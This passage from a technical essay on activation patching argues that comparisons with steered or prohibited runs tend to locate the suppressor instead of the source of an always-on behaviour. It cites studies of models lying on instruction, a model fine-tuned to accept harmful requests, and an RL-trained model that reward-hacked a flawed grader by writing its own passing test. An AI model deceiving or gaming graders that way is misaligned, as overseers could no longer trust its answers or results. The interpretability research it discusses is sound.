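| 4 | +1 | 5 | −1 | −5 |

The default run scores +5 and the steered run −5, a gap of 10. The restoring patches are applied with the steering left on. Layers 1 and 2 each added 1 in both runs, so restoring either layer's output changes nothing and R is 0. Restoring layer 3's output replaces −2 with +2, so the stream goes from −2 before the layer to 0 after it. Layer 4 then receives 0 and adds 0, so the score is 0 and R = (0 + 5) / 10 = 0.5. Restoring only layer 4's output replaces −1 with +1, which gives a score of −3 and an R of 0.2.

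Restoring layers 3 and 4 together gives −2 + 2 + 1 = 1, and R is 0.6. The missing 0.4 comes from the subtracted 4, which stays in the stream and lowers the final score directly. A researcher who added up the components' contributions would find 40% of the effect unaccounted for and might look for another component that doesn't exist.

Patching therefore attributes the behaviour to layers 3 and 4, which only amplify their input, and none of it to layer 1. Patches that remove the behaviour have the same problem. Copying layer 1's output from the steered run into the default run replaces 1 with 1, so the score stays at +5. Yet if layer 1 added nothing, every number in the default run would be 0. The two kinds of patch give matching results, but both fail to identify layer 1 as the origin.

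In a real model, the fractions would not add up this neatly, because layers don't respond in such simple proportions and most models rescale the residual stream before computing the next word. A later layer might also counteract the steering, in which case restoring its usual output would lower the score. The scores would still be 0 before the subtraction and 1 immediately after it.

Those two facts make a layer sweep of the residual stream almost worthless here. R is 0 at every layer before the subtraction and 1 at every layer after it, so the jump comes at the layer the researcher chose for the subtraction. At that layer, R depends on the order of operations. R is 1 if the software copies in the default activation after subtracting the vector. If it copies first, R is 0, because the copy replaces a value with itself and the subtraction then goes ahead as before.

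The choice of layer also limits the search. Steering tends to work best near the middle of a model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested where steering had reliable effects and chose layer 16 of 34, layer 22 of 48 and layer 13 of 28 in its three models. If the comparison run were steered at those layers, patching would give no information about roughly the first half of each model.

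### Steering at every layer

Subtracting at every layer spreads the change out. In the toy model, suppose the researcher subtracts 1 after each of the four layers. The stream then runs 0, −1, −3 and −4.75, so the steered run scores −4.75 and the gap is 9.75. The recovered fractions become:

| Layer | Its output restored, steered once | Its output restored, steered at every layer | Whole stream restored, steered once | Whole stream restored, steered at every layer |
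|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 2 now gets some credit because its input stream has changed. Restoring the whole stream now closes the gap only at the end, because the later subtractions still take place. The last column rises smoothly from 0.51 to 1 because fewer subtractions remain, not because the model builds up the German layer by layer.

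Layer 1 still shows no difference between the two runs, because it adds the same amount whatever its input. Steering earlier or at more layers helps only with components that respond to the change, and the components that always produce German may not respond.

If the direction is projected out after every layer, the next projection deletes any German that a patch brings back. In the toy model, every component therefore scores 0, and restoring the whole stream works only after the final projection. This makes the German seem to come from the end of the model. In a real model, a patch could bring back only the parts of the behaviour that lie outside the projected direction.

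### How far can a behaviour be steered off?

All of this assumes that steering stops the behaviour. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues it usually only weakened it. They measured how much probability the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the answer that showed the behaviour, averaged over 50 two-option questions. They also tried a system prompt that asked for the opposite behaviour:

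| Behaviour | No suppressor | Vector subtracted | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

After the subtraction, the model still favoured refusing. Adding a suppressing prompt brought refusal down to 0.41, but the two runs would then differ by a prompt as well as a vector, so their tokens would no longer be identical. The alternative is to steer more strongly, but Panickssery and colleagues found that this degraded the quality of free-form answers, so they limited the strength. These results come from an old model, and most of the behaviours were far from always on.

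Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, study defaults on a much larger scale. They built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and added each vector at several layers and at strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, and they used a third model's answers to check the judge. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points at full strength. They call it steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm and exaggeration.

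The audit by Zeng and colleagues doesn't show that an always-on behaviour is hard to suppress. They only steered towards each trait, and a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that defaults resist steering. They list the lack of systematic steering in the opposite direction as a limitation.

When Zeng and colleagues added the vector for humour to gpt-oss, its humour score unexpectedly fell by 27 points on average. Adding the vector for emotional containment (staying calm when a user is distressed) lowered that trait's score by 15. If steering towards a trait can weaken it, a fall in the trait after steering away from it is poor evidence that the vector represents the trait, because the steering may just have disturbed the model. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same size, which would have helped distinguish between these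 explanations.

The researchers also added vectors for two traits at once in Qwen. Among 120 pairs of steerable traits, 40 ended with both traits much weaker than when each was steered alone. This never happened in the 51 pairs that included a natural trait. This suggests that defaults are hard to weaken by accident, although the researchers were also steering towards the default in each of those 51 pairs.

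When a model cannot supply both halves of the contrast, the vector can come from a related model. Zeng and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, which refused to produce the examples needed for an "evil" vector. They took the vector from a publicly available fine-tuned version that did produce them and added it to the unmodified model, whose average evil score reached 62 at the best layer. A researcher could likewise compute a German vector in a related model that answers in both languages and subtract it from the model that always answers in German. It is not known whether the vector would still work after the fine-tuning that made German permanent. Even if it did, other vectors might also steer well.

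### What else the vector changes

The two runs should differ only in language, but steering is rarely that selective. Ong and colleagues steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and scored every answer for 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, only 47 to 52 of the 67 steering vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. Those that did typically changed many others too. Side effects appeared in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered.

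The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. So the side effects come from the particular directions, not just from disturbing the model. About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. If subtracting the German vector also made the always-German model terse, patching would find components that control length along with any that control language.

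Comparing steering vectors predicts side effects poorly. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement explained 23%. No such measure could do very well, because it has the same value whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the effects often differ. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

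Training can also link behaviours, so that steering one on brings out another. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented characters with two behaviours each. One of them, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The fine-tuned model did neither. When the researchers added a vector for the duck style, it discouraged human friendships in up to 70% of its answers. For two other characters, the second behaviour reached 60% and 90%. These are the best results from a sweep over layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges. Without the fine-tuning, steering the same model did not bring out the second behaviour.

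They tried to separate the two behaviours by projecting the direction for the second out of the vector for the first, but the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% of answers for Ducky and 70% and 80% for the others. Removing a known unwanted direction from a vector therefore does not guarantee that the unwanted behaviour won't appear.

All of these experiments steered towards a behaviour, and Hahm and colleagues did not test steering one off. By analogy, doing so might also switch off another behaviour that training had tied to it. For example, if the German fine-tuning data also happened to be formal, subtracting the German vector might make the answers informal as well as English.

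### Text that has the same effect as a vector

Prompts and steering can both suppress a behaviour, and Akar found text that does nearly the same thing as a vector. Akar starts with an ordinary model that answers English questions in English, adds the German vector at four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer, and records the resulting activations. A search program then looks for 20 tokens that produce the same activations without steering when appended to the question. It starts from a row of x's and swaps one token at a time for 250 steps, keeping the swap that brings the activations closest to the target.

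With these suffixes, the models answered in German on 87% to 100% of 30 test questions, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which reached 90% with the vector itself. When the search targeted a German opening sentence instead of the vector's activations, Gemma reached only 37%. The suffixes are mostly gibberish, and starting the search from "Please answer in German" made little difference.

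The reverse also worked, though less well. Akar measured how each suffix had changed the activations, averaged the changes over the 30 questions and added the average back as a steering vector. This vector made Gemma answer in German 80% of the time.

A prompt and a vector can therefore put a model into much the same state just before it answers. Suppose a researcher uses one to check the other, and patching with "Answer in English" and patching with a subtracted vector both point to the same late heads. Those heads may simply be responding to the shared state, so the agreement would be weak evidence of where the German comes from.

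Comparisons made with a suffix and with a subtracted vector can give completely different results for the early layers, even if both produce identical answers. A suffix acts through those layers, because the model has to read its tokens and pass the information on to later positions, and patching can trace that process. Subtracting a vector at layer L changes nothing in the layers before L, so patching has nothing to trace there.

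Akar steered towards German in models that could already answer in either language, and tested only one other behaviour, refusal, for which the match was weaker. So the result doesn't establish that an instruction like "Answer in English" has the same effect on an always-German model as subtracting a German vector. This could be tested with the reverse procedure, by measuring how the instruction changes the activations compared with the neutral "Answer in writing", adding the average change as a vector with no instruction present, and checking whether the model answers in English.

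## Does a suppressed model lack the behaviour or only hold it back?

When the always-German model is suppressed and answers in English, the components that produce German may have stopped, or they may still be running while a later step cancels their effect. The answer looks the same in both cases, but patching gives different results. If the components are inactive in the suppressed run, restoring their activations from the normal run brings the German back, so a researcher can find them. If they are still running, their activations are much the same in both runs, and restoring them changes almost nothing.

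### Three ways to get an English answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default run scores +6 and the suppressed run −4. An English question would give −4 by itself, a component G adds 10 towards German, and a later component N can cancel some or all of what G adds. Three different states then produce the same English answer:

| State of the model | G adds | N adds | Score | R if G is restored | R if N is restored |
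|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default run | +10 | 0 | +6 | – | – |
| Machinery off | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Late override | +10 | −10 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial suppression | +4 | −4 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Patching attributes the German fully to G only when the machinery is off. In a late override, it attributes none of the German to G, although G is the only source. Campbell and colleagues' lying Llama may be a case of late override, since it appears to show a reversal around layers 19 to 23.

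The table assumes that N's contribution does not depend on G. If N responds to German by cancelling it, restoring G would also strengthen N, so R for G could be close to 0 even in a run where the machinery had been off.

### Forbidding a word

The most detailed evidence comes from a similar setting, in which the instruction forbids one word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested the 28-layer chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer. The prompts are split equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative completions and surreal scenes. Rana requested a one-word answer to each prompt, with and without an added prohibition such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with the prohibition, 40,000 in all.

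Rana's measure of how strongly the model favours the word without the prohibition is called semantic pressure:

P₀ = sum over spellings of P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)

The spellings differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. The second factor means that "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. P₁ is the same quantity as P₀ but with the prohibition, so P₀ − P₁ is the amount of suppression.

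| Semantic pressure P₀ | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve fitted to all the samples, 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)), rises from 5% at zero pressure to 45% at full pressure. It fits the averages well, but prompts with the same pressure vary widely.

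The prompts in the bottom row are the most relevant because the model nearly always gives the expected word without the prohibition. Rana counts a prompt as a success if the model's most likely answer under the prohibition avoids the word. High-pressure prompts produced 465 successes and 438 failures. The prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the successes and by 0.19 in the failures. Some of that gap follows from the definition of success, because a word with a low probability is unlikely to be the top answer.

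Rana used the logit lens to see where the two groups separate. This method converts the residual stream after each layer into next-token probabilities as if no more layers followed. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word's probability is near zero in every condition. Without the prohibition, it then rises almost identically in both groups, to 0.93 in the high-pressure successes and 0.94 in the failures. With the prohibition, it keeps rising to 0.86 in the failures, but in the successes it peaks around layer 25 and then falls to 0.22.

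A late override would produce a rise followed by a fall. However, the final 0.22 overstates the word's remaining probability, because the logit lens tracks only the word's first token, which other words may share. Suppression of 0.90 leaves the complete word with an average probability of at most 0.10, so more than half of the 0.22 must belong to other continuations.

Rana also measured how much each component adds directly to the forbidden word's logit. At the last layer, in high-pressure successes, the feed-forward block still adds 9.7 and attention subtracts 1.2. In failures, the feed-forward block adds 12.4 and attention subtracts 0.8. The smaller addition and larger subtraction in successes suggest partial suppression as well as late override. The 9.7 is hard to interpret alone, because adding the same amount to every word's logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

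### Restoring the forbidden word

The patching experiment used 250 prompts, 50 from each pressure band, split equally between successes and failures. Rana copied the residual stream from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position just before the answer. This is a restoring patch, and it changed the word's probability as follows:

| Prompts | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
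|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | less than 0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | less than 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Restoring late activations raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 where the suppression had worked and lowered it by up to 0.15 where the suppression had failed. Rana concludes that the prohibition acts through the late layers, in opposite directions for the two groups.

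The largest value, +0.38 at layer 27, only measures how much the prohibition had lowered the word's probability, on average, in these successes. Layer 27 is the last layer, and a residual-stream patch there always reproduces the other run's prediction.

The negative values depend on the choice of prompts. Rana took the same number of failures from every pressure band, and in low-pressure failures the prohibition had *raised* the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Restoring the earlier state undoes that rise. If the sample contained only high-pressure failures, patching after the last layer would have to raise the probability from about 0.86 to 0.94.

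Results from the layers just before the end are more informative about late override. Restoring the stream after layer 25 recovers at most 0.07, less than a fifth of the 0.38. The two remaining layers remove most of the word's probability again, using the prohibition still present at earlier positions. They can therefore suppress the word almost unaided, but this doesn't show that they do all the suppressing in an unpatched run. The zeros in the early layers rule out little, because Rana patched a single position and later layers could still read the prohibition from the others.

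These figures come from the paper's second version. The first version had several errors, including patches that reused a state altered by earlier patches, and Rana reran every experiment. The study covers one model and one-word answers.

A forbidden word also differs from a trained-in disposition. Qwen says "Paris" because the question asks for the capital of France, whereas the always-German model answers in German whatever the question and has to produce German again at every word. It would take an experiment to find out whether a model overrides such a disposition in its last few layers, as Qwen seems to do with "Paris".

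### Naming what is forbidden

Forbidding a word by name can make a model more likely to use it. In Rana's data, the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This happened mostly at low pressure, where the model was unlikely to use the word without the prohibition.

Attention patterns did not predict when the model would fail. The model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

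In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models. Each of their 5,000 prompts forbids a word and then continues with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the prohibition than long after it, though the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS showed little or no such difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it, since any recently mentioned word may be more likely for a while.

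They also disabled attention heads one at a time. About 27% of the heads had been making the forbidden word more likely, 30% had been making it less likely, and the rest had little effect. 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the increase. A suppressed run can therefore contain heads that promote the behaviour only because the instruction named it, and these heads might contribute nothing in the default run.

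For the always-German model, this is a reason to prefer "Answer in English" to "Do not answer in German". Rana makes a similar recommendation but didn't test other wordings. The positive instruction also has a drawback. *S* can turn negative because the logit of "The" has risen while that of "Der" has not changed. The German machinery would then still be running at full strength, even though "The" had the higher logit. Comparing the logit of "Der" in the two runs would reveal this.

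### Identical text, different activations

A model can write exactly the same text in two different internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt asks the model to copy a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying. The researchers measure how closely the activations on the copied sentence align with the direction that represents the word, using the directions of other words as a baseline.

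The word was more strongly represented after "think about" than after "don't think about" in every model, but in most models it was above baseline even after "don't think about". The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. By the final layer, the word's representation had returned to baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but was still above it in the older Claude 3 models.

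Sentences such as "I don't often think about aquariums" differed much less from their positive versions, or not at all. So the difference depends on an instruction or an incentive, not just on a "don't" near the word. But the word's representation may be above baseline after "don't think" only because the word appears in the prompt. The experiment also used few prompt templates, and the direction for a word may represent other things too.

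*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) repeated the comparison in a model that handles images and text. The model always produced the same caption, but in layers 37 to 61 the word's direction was stronger after "imagine" than after "do not think about" for 95–99% of concepts. An unrelated concept showed no consistent difference. Anthropic also describes activation patterns in Claude that each correspond to a word and can be active when Claude isn't writing it.

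Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes to test whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still represents a concept it has been told to avoid. They asked for descriptions, such as one of an Arctic environment, and added an instruction to include the white bear, to leave it out, or no instruction at all. The probe scores how strongly the activations indicate the concept, from 0 to 1. Averaged over all tokens at layer 1, the scores were 0.16 with no instruction, 0.79 with the instruction to leave the concept out and 0.76 with the instruction to include it. Across all layers and models, though, asking for the concept generally gave higher scores than forbidding it.

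An average over all tokens can include the instruction, so the probe may partly be detecting that the prompt mentions a white bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade the concept without naming it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and the score was still 0.66. The words "white bear" therefore can't be the only cause, but the probe could still be detecting the concept from the description. When only the last token was used, the forbidden concept was most detectable in layers 1 to 4 and then faded.

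They describe their evidence as correlational, and using it to locate a behaviour raises a further problem. A model has to represent "German" to follow an instruction not to use it, so a probe that detects German in the suppressed run could be detecting the instruction's content while the mechanism that writes German is inactive.

### A trained-in behaviour under a prohibition

One experiment does apply a suppressing prompt to a behaviour that researchers had trained in. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. They then tested it with a safety prompt, which says to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious prompt, which says to accept everything. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model accepted:

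| System prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Safety | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Malicious | 76.1% | 100.0% |

This behaviour is always on for harmful requests and provides the most direct evidence in this section. The safety prompt reversed the verdict on about three quarters of the requests but didn't return the model to its original state, since the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues infer that a default persona, shared across contexts, still influences the model when a system prompt instructs it to behave differently.

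The 26.2% is an average over many requests, and it could arise in at least two ways. The prompt might turn the trained machinery off for most requests and leave it untouched for the rest. Or it might shift the model towards refusal by a similar amount on every request, in which case the machinery would still be active behind many of the refusals. Acceptance scores for each request would help distinguish these cases, because many refusals by a small margin would suggest partial suppression. Zhao and colleagues patched between the fine-tuned and original models, but not between runs with and without the safety prompt.

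The prompt would also need changes before it could be used for a comparison run, because it limits the reply to exactly one word, "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", which changes the format as well as the decision. The 26.2% therefore measures verdicts, not harmful answers.

In another experiment, a prohibition had no visible effect. Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on coding problems with a flawed grader. The model learned to supply its own test function, which passed any code. It cheated this way in 54.7% of answers under a general "helpful assistant" prompt, 53.6% under a prompt that forbade reward hacking, and 41.8% with no system prompt. The rates varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences mean little. A researcher could not use this prohibition to make a suppressed run.

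### What happens to the sample when failures are dropped

The usual practice of dropping failed suppressions can change the sample a lot, as Rana's data show. The 1,876 successes have an average semantic pressure of 0.39, compared with 0.80 for the 624 failures. Half of the successes come from the lowest pressure band, where the prohibition lowered the word's probability by only 0.02. In these cases the model avoided a word it was unlikely to use anyway.

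Also requiring the behaviour in the default run removes most of those cases but leaves a subtler bias. Without the prohibition, the model gives the forbidden word nearly the same probability on high-pressure prompts where suppression succeeds as on those where it fails, and the late layers make nearly the same contributions. Dropping the 438 failures therefore selects the prompts on which the *suppressor* was most effective. The patching results would then reflect an unusually strong override, and the remaining sample would not show that it fails about half the time.

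Applied to Zhao and colleagues' model, the same filter would discard the 26.2% of requests that the model still accepted, making the suppression look complete. Those are the requests on which the training best withstood the prompt.

The check can also be too lenient. If the model breaks the prohibition in a quarter of its answers to a question, a single sampled answer will pass three times out of four, but sixteen samples will all pass only about 1% of the time. For the always-German model, the researcher could sample several answers to each question, record how far *S* fell, and report the patching results separately for questions with strong and weak suppression. Questions where German was only narrowly suppressed would then not count the same as questions where it had almost disappeared.

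## Why can patching find the suppressor instead of the behaviour?

Patching gives credit only to activations that differ between the two runs. When a researcher makes the second run by suppressing the behaviour, the suppressor is the difference they introduced. A component that produces German in both runs gets no credit, even if all the German comes from it.

If a component's activation is the same in both runs, restoring it replaces a value with itself, so R is 0, and a removing patch changes nothing either. The model and the question are the same in both runs, so an activation can differ only because one prompt contains "Answer in English" and the other the neutral "Answer in writing". Patching can therefore find only components whose activations the instruction changed, and the source of the German may not be one of them.

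In a real model, few activations stay exactly the same. To see how much credit a small difference earns, suppose that the score is a plain sum of what the components add and that no component influences another. The recovered fraction of a component is then

R = (what it adds in the default run − what it adds in the suppressed run) / (default score − suppressed score)

This formula includes only the change in a component's contribution between the runs. If the gap between the runs is 5, a component that adds 4 in the default run and 3.5 in the suppressed run gets an R of 0.1. So does a component that adds 0.5 in the default run and nothing in the suppressed run. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds an arbitrary threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would discard the component that adds 4, even if it were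 the only source of the German.

### Three small models

Each of these models has a component W, which is the source of the German, and another component that responds to the instruction.

The override model has a late override like the one in the previous section. W, the source, adds 4 to the score in both runs. I, which overrides it, adds 0 in the default run and −5 in the suppressed run, so the scores are 4 and −1. R is again 0 for W and 1 for I. Yet deleting W from the default run would lower the score to 0 and end the preference for German, while deleting I would change nothing.

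In the gate model, I switches W off. The question alone gives a score of −1, and W adds 5 only when I is silent, so the score is again 4 with I silent and −1 with I active. Restoring W's output brings back the 5, and so does restoring I to silence, because W can then run again. R is therefore 1 for both.

In the reversal model, W sends a signal of 4 to a later component, F, in both runs. F passes the signal on unchanged in the default run and flips its sign in the suppressed run, so the scores are 4 and −4. Restoring W has no effect, but restoring F's output gives an R of 1.

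The table shows the score after each intervention. "Removed" means a removing patch, and the last column is the score with W's output set to zero in the default run.

| Model | Default score | Suppressed score | W restored | I or F restored | W removed | I or F removed | W deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Gate | 4 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
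| Reversal | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Restoring and removing patches identify the same component in all three models, but in the override and reversal models it is the wrong one. Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends patching in both directions, but that doesn't help here because both directions use values from the same two runs, and W has the same value in each. Mueller also suggests switching components off, which would reveal W. Nadaf reserves zeroing a component for cases with no contrasting pair. W is such a case, because the two runs provide only one value for it.

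A variation on the override hides W completely. Suppose that I cancels whatever W adds and subtracts 1 more, so that it subtracts 5 when W adds 4 and subtracts 9 when W adds 8. The suppressed score is then −1 whatever W does, so no change to W in that run can affect it. Mueller gives the example of a boulder rolling towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

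The gate model has a different problem. Both components get full credit, and the fractions don't show that I acts through W. Path patching can show this because it lets a patch reach only a chosen later component, whereas an ordinary patch affects all of them. If the researcher restores I but lets only W receive the restored value, W switches on and the score rises to 4. If every component except W receives it, the score stays at −1.

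Tracing paths between components can take too much computation in large models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, traced paths between attention heads in models with 2 and 14 billion parameters, but for this reason measured only each head's direct effect on the output at 70 billion.

Even in the gate model, if W only passes on a signal that an earlier component, U, sends in both runs, patching finds I and W but misses U.

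### Lying as a reversal

The lying experiments on Llama 2 fit the reversal model fairly well. Campbell and colleagues wanted to know how a model lies when told to, and the heads they found in layers 19 to 23 are a reasonable answer. But a researcher could have run the same experiment to find the source of honest answers. Since restoring these heads brings back most of the honesty, that researcher might conclude that the model's honest answers come from them.

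This would be wrong by Campbell and colleagues' own account, in which the lying model first works out the truth and then negates it. They conclude that anyone looking for a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the prompt should look in layers before the range that patching picked out.

Their account relies on probes, which show that activations contain information about truth but not that the model uses it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instead deleted components, zeroing the outputs of feed-forward blocks and attention heads while a model was lying. Zeroing some of them up to about layer 15 often made the model tell the truth again. So the model could still answer honestly despite the instruction to lie, and it didn't need the zeroed components to do so. This result doesn't single out the reversal model, because deleting I would restore the default answer in the override and gate models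 too. Deleting F in the reversal model, however, would leave a score of 0, so if lying is a reversal, the zeroed components probably carry the instruction to whatever does the flipping.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. Honesty was the model's default: on simple affirmative statements, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 97.3% of the time with the neutral prompt, 97.1% with the truthful one and 10.3% with the deceptive one. They also broke the activations down into features with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. On statements about cities, the features under the truthful and deceptive prompts differed most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under the truthful and neutral prompts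 differed less.

Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which word the model chooses. They trained a separate probe for each prompt, and every probe could predict the model's answer. But the probes would work just as well if the signal had reversed, so they don't show that the signal is unchanged. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence can't prove how the model produces the lie.

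Reversal may not be limited to lying. Yang and colleagues also asked models whether an object was on the left or the right. In one version the prompt gave the answer from the relevant person's viewpoint, and in the other the model had to work out the answer from someone else's viewpoint. The direction separating left from right was similar in the early layers of both versions, but diverged in later layers when the viewpoint changed. They didn't run patching on this task, but it might have found where the model changes viewpoint rather than where it first represents left and right.

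Pandey's results show that the components that switch a behaviour on or off can be separate from the knowledge the behaviour draws on. Pandey looked for attention heads that matter both when a model judges a false statement and when a user pressures it to agree with one. Zeroing these heads in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging facts only moved from 69% to 70%. Accuracy also barely changed in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A third model's accuracy was 50% before and after, the same as guessing on a true-or-false task, so that result is uninformative. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user and do not hold its factual knowledge.

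### A control for choosing between context and memory

What patching finds depends on which contrast the researcher chooses. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) shows this with three contrasts on the same model. One example prompt contains the false statement "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction and a question about the capital of France. The correct answer is Paris if the instruction is to ignore the context, and London if it is to listen only to the context.

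They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to follow both instructions. Neither answer is therefore an always-on default, and the evidence comes from a similar setting. They then copied the outputs of attention layers at the last token from one run to another and searched for a small set of layers that was enough to change the answer:

| What differs between the runs | Example | Layers found |
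|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Ignore the context, or listen only to it | 12–16 |
| The question, with the context ignored | The capital of France, or of Italy | 13–18 and 24 |
| The context, with the context followed | The capital of France is London, or Rome | Mainly from about 24 |

When only the instruction differed, patching layers 12 to 16 switched the answer from London to Paris and back. This switch alone does not show whether those layers fetch the answer. In the run where patching produced the context's answer, that answer remained improbable until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and that later layers fetch the answer from it. Layer 24 seems especially important, because neither kind of answer could be transferred well without patching that layer.

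This resembles the gate model, with layers 12 to 16 as the switch. The instruction contrast located the switch, but finding where the model retrieves the answers took other contrasts. The layers for the instruction also partly overlap with those for answers from memory.

Minder and colleagues could find both kinds of answer because the answer varies with the question. For example, it changes from Paris to Rome when the question is about Italy. Similarly, researchers can study lying by contrasting true statements with false ones. They can't make such a contrast with the always-German model, because its tendency to use German doesn't vary between ordinary questions. The confound is therefore more serious for an always-on behaviour than for the behaviours in these studies.

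Minder and colleagues went on to look for a single direction in the residual stream that records which source to use. They trained a direction u at layer 16 so that swapping only the part of the activation along u between two runs would swap the answer. Then they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that part by hand:

h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu

Here c was 6 for answers from the context and −6 for answers from memory. The fine-tuned model gave both correct answers for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when given written instructions. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary chat model, which did much worse with written instructions. It failed completely in the base model, which has no chat training, unless the prompt included examples. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models.

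This is strong evidence that the control works. Setting c to −6 makes the model answer "Paris", but it doesn't show where the model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

### Separating the request from the context

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used pairs in which two things differ at once. Suppose that the source prompt contains a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the destination prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the destination run, one layer at a time. There are three possible outcomes:

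- The model answers "Bob", so the patch had no effect.
- It answers "Valencia", so the patch carried over a finished answer.
- It answers "Paris", so the patch carried over the request for a city, and later layers applied it to the new story.

In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 had no effect, and patches after layer 27 carried over the source prompt's finished answer. When patched between layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source prompt's question about the destination prompt's story as accurately as it answered ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on up to 15 tasks, keeping only the 106 model-task pairs where the model could do the task. In 98 of those pairs, patching at the best layer gave the correct answer at least 70% of its usual probability.

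If both prompts had contained the same story, the experiment could not have distinguished a patch carrying the request for a city from one carrying the finished answer. Both would have produced "Paris", and R could have been 1 for either. The usual suppressed run has this weakness because its prompt contains the same question as the default prompt and differs only in the instruction.

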